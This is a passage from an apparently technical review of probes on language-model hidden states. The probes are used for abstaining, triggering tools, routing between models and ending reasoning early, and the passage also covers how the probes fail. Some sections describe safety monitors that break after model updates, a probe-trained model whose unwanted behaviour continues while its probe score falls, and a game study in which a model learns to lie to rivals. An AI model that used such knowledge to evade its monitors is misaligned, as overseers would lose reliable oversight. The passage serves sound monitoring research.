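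Without further training, the policy also worked on two new benchmarks. The policy and versions built for two larger models raised accuracy on these benchmarks by 6.9 points on average and beat HaMI in 19 of 24 comparisons. But the policy assesses only whether a question can be answered, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, including the associated hallucinations that are hardest for probes to detect.

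### Looking something up

Developers have used models' internal states to trigger searches for some time. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists three such systems: CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a wider range of tools. The tasks require calculations, facts, or the result of following a procedure, and each type comes in easy, medium and hard versions. An easy factual task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to give a fact about an invented entity.

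The researchers first had each of six models attempt the tasks without tools. If a model failed a task, they labelled that task as needing a tool for that model. A linear probe on the model's hidden states at the end of the request predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. To act on the prediction, the researchers started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue.

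This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut a similar number of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also stopped using tools on tasks where they needed them. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task. In a separate test on agents that search for information, it removed up to 56% of search calls with no loss of accuracy.

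The losses were largest on medium tasks, at 3.4 points, compared with 1.1 on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones. A model solves medium tasks only some of the time, so a decision rule matters most there. On easy and hard tasks, a probe can score well by recognising trillion-scale arithmetic or a made-up name. The Llama models also partly ignored the opening sentence, and Sun and colleagues had to force the format of the reply to control them.

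A simpler method may reduce tool use as much. In *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025), the model begins a short draft and searches only if the draft's token probabilities show enough uncertainty. On five sets of questions, this removed 70 to 90% of searches and was at least as accurate as searching every time. The reductions have different baselines, since Sun's models were already choosing when to use a tool. Still, anyone proposing a hidden-state probe for this purpose should show that it works better than the draft method.

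Both methods estimate whether the model needs help (p in the formula above), but not r, the chance that the search will supply the answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) comes closer. Its predictor compares the model's final hidden states with and without the retrieved passages and estimates how much the passages would improve the answer. The system has to fetch the passages first, so this saves the work of writing answers but not the work of searching. The training also adjusts the model, so the predictor isn't relying only on a signal that was already there.

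### Choosing a model

A router sends each question to one of several models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for every model in a pool of five and chose the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of success, cᵢ the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ the weight on cost. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1 the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the router chooses the expensive model. With λ = 0.3 they are 0.77 and 0.65, and it chooses the cheap one.

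On a set of competition mathematics problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the best model, GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, at 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it matched the best model's 93.3% at a reported saving of 37%, although the published costs of $1.15 for the router and $1.75 for the model give a saving of 34%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more mistake would have lowered accuracy by over three points. On school word problems, a small mathematics model was as accurate as the expensive one at about a seventh of the cost, so a developer could have used it for every question without a router.

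Each of these probes reads the hidden states of the model it evaluates, so every candidate has to process the question before the router can choose. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) avoids this by using the hidden states of one small model, the scout, to predict how well the other models will do. The scout also predicts how many tokens each model will write, which matters because reasoning models are billed by the token. On one coding benchmark, a single model's output was 11 to 121 times longer on its long problems than on its short ones.

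Predicting the length saved 9 to 33% on eight of nine benchmarks, compared with a router that used the same success predictions but assumed a typical length for every question. On the coding benchmark, the router reached 90% of the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest cheap model in the pool, at 49% of its cost.

These savings come with some loss of accuracy. Even at its most accurate setting, the router scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model on seven of the nine benchmarks. On three benchmarks it did no better than a random mixture of the models. The scout is also a different model from those it judges, so its success is not evidence that those models represent their own limits. Its success is consistent with the earlier finding that external predictors can predict a model's success about as well as predictors that use the model's own hidden states.

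### Ending the reasoning early

Reasoning models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A probe can monitor the hidden states and end the reasoning once its score passes a threshold. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* uses a probe that predicts whether the current intermediate answer is correct. Two later papers instead look for the point at which the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts which option the model chooses in a multiple-choice exam, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) was tested mainly on mathematics. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) needs no probe. It repeatedly inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and ends the reasoning when that uncertainty levels off.

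| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cautious threshold | 19% | 88.6%, unchanged |
| The same, looser threshold | 24% | 88.2% |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | 26% | 98% of the full figure |
| *Reasoning Theater* | 68% | 97% of the full figure |
| *Entropy After ‹/Think›* | 12–22% | unchanged |

The methods were tested on different benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The 68% comes from multiple-choice exam questions, where a model may need little reasoning to choose an answer.

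The probes do better than cutting off every solution at the same point. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* reports 87.4% accuracy for its probe and about 82.5% for a fixed cutoff at similar token use. But the method without a probe saves nearly as much as the mathematics probes do, and a separate model can apply it. Its developers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model should stop.

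Stopping reasoning early also requires a less informative signal than declining to answer does. If further reasoning wouldn't change the answer, ending it saves money even when the answer is wrong. *TERMINATOR* (2026) relies on this and trains its probe to detect that the final answer has appeared, regardless of whether it is right. A good early-stopping probe may therefore be useless for detecting errors.

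### New topics and formats

The drop from 380 to 20 in the worked example was invented, but real probes do lose accuracy this way. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tried 130 detector designs and tested the best on three benchmarks of true and false text. These detectors worked well on new examples from the benchmark used for training but failed to generalise to the others. Training on two benchmarks in turn helped only in some cases.

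Changing the type of problem can do more damage in one direction than in the other. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) sets a threshold so that no more than 5% of the partial solutions it approves should contain an error. When the threshold was set on plain arithmetic and applied to school word problems, 14.8% of the approved solutions contained an error, compared with 5.1% when it was set on word problems and applied to arithmetic. Word problems may allow more kinds of mistake, such as misreading the question, that don't occur in the plain arithmetic the detector was trained on.

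The mathematical guarantee behind methods of this kind holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses probes to predict failures in models that control robots, where a warning might stop the robot before it drops something. One common method always produced a threshold, but it met its target for false alarms in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Another method, Learn-then-Test, met its target far more often on new tasks, partly because it returns no threshold when it can't support one, in which case the developer at least knows that the probe isn't ready.

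Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies models that mix up facts stated in the prompt. Its probe, left unchanged, still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence when the researchers used new vocabulary, new filler text or more distracting material. The advantage held in all six models for each change alone, and in five of six when the researchers combined two changes. The probe probably kept working because the task stayed the same, and a move from trivia to mathematics is a much larger change.

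This kind of shift lowers the AUROC on labelled questions from the new topic. Without labels, a developer may see the share of flagged questions change, but a steady share doesn't prove that the signal is flagging the right questions.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A probe's threshold can stop working even while the probe still ranks questions correctly. If a change in the model adds the same amount to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but many more scores may cross the threshold. Suppose this happens to the probe in the worked example, and it begins to flag 97% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The system then gives 280 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and the system's total score falls from 380 to 253 because it refuses so many questions.

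Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes that flag harmful requests. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

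Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without any new labels. This repair is harder for a competence probe. A harmless prompt is still harmless after an update, but the new model may incorrectly answer a question the old model got right, or correctly answer one it got wrong. The developer has to run the stored questions through the new model and grade the answers before resetting the threshold.

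Thresholds can miss an accuracy target even when the kind of data hasn't changed. Milios and Pal fixed their router's settings on one part of a benchmark and applied them to another part. The router missed its accuracy target by 2.2 to 5.3 points on six benchmarks.

### Probes built for an earlier version

Further training can also move the signal to a different direction, so that an old probe ranks badly as well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models and left the probes unchanged while the models were updated. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of cases. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1 to 3%. Newly trained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations.

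Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions and fitting a map between their hidden states. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC, which was the modest standard for success. Shire and Kim tried similar maps and found that they preserved the ranking but often left the threshold wrong. With one kind of map, the false alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

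Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its original performance. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model went through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. An unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe that the researchers refitted at every stage still fell to 0.792, so about half the loss remained.

None of these three papers tested competence probes, which have an extra weakness because their labels also go out of date. If fine-tuning teaches a model medicine, the old medical labels become wrong, and a probe that still reproduces them perfectly will cause the fine-tuned model to decline questions it can now answer. A sign of this problem is that the probe agrees with the old labels but not with the fine-tuned model's results.

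A signal can stop being informative when developers use it as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Passing validation while measuring something else

The hardest failure to notice is a probe that never measured the intended property. Jayabahu (2026) illustrates this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

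With an ally, the true value and the value the model should say are always the same, so we can't tell which of the two a probe trained only on allies detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true value and its AUROC for the value the model should say must add up to 1.

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second result proves that the true value was still readable, though a researcher who saw only the first might conclude that the model had hidden or erased it. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, so its better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

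Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted for a new prompt with one carried over from an earlier prompt. Both probes were right about every held-out ally, but on rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

These are truth probes in an artificial game, but the argument applies directly to competence. If nearly all of a model's wrong answers in the training set concern obscure people, then "the model will fail" and "this person is obscure" are almost the same label, and testing on more questions from the same source can't distinguish them. Output consistency can be confused with correctness in the same way.

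Comparing probes with simpler signals can also mislead. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) creates artificial labels from a formula that uses only the model's outputs, so hidden states cannot add information. Some probes still appeared to improve on the outputs in as many as 20% of evaluations. A small gain over token probabilities is therefore weak evidence that hidden states add information, unless it has passed a test like this.

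### Checks before relying on a signal

Before using a competence signal to make decisions, a user should:

1. Decide what a wrong answer costs, then compare the system's score with the scores for answering everything and for declining everything. A high AUROC is no substitute, because it ignores both the cost and the threshold.
2. Grade the model's answers to a sample of real questions, with the same prompt, tools and reasoning setting that users will get. The sample needs plenty of errors. If a probe catches 40 of 50 wrong answers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. In the worked example, that is the difference between a score of 263 and one of 461.
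3. Report the share of wrong answers caught and right answers flagged at the chosen threshold, separately for each topic. An average can hide a subject where the probe fails completely.
4. Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question, with token probabilities, and with agreement among several answers. If one of these does as well, it is usually easier to maintain.
5. Collect cases that separate competence from its usual companions, especially confident errors about famous subjects and correct answers about obscure ones.
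6. Send the flagged questions to the planned fallback and measure how often it gets them right. Its average accuracy on all questions will probably be too optimistic.
7. Keep a set of questions with known answers, and run it again after every change to the model or the prompt. Grade the new answers, check the ranking, and set the threshold again even if the ranking hasn't moved.
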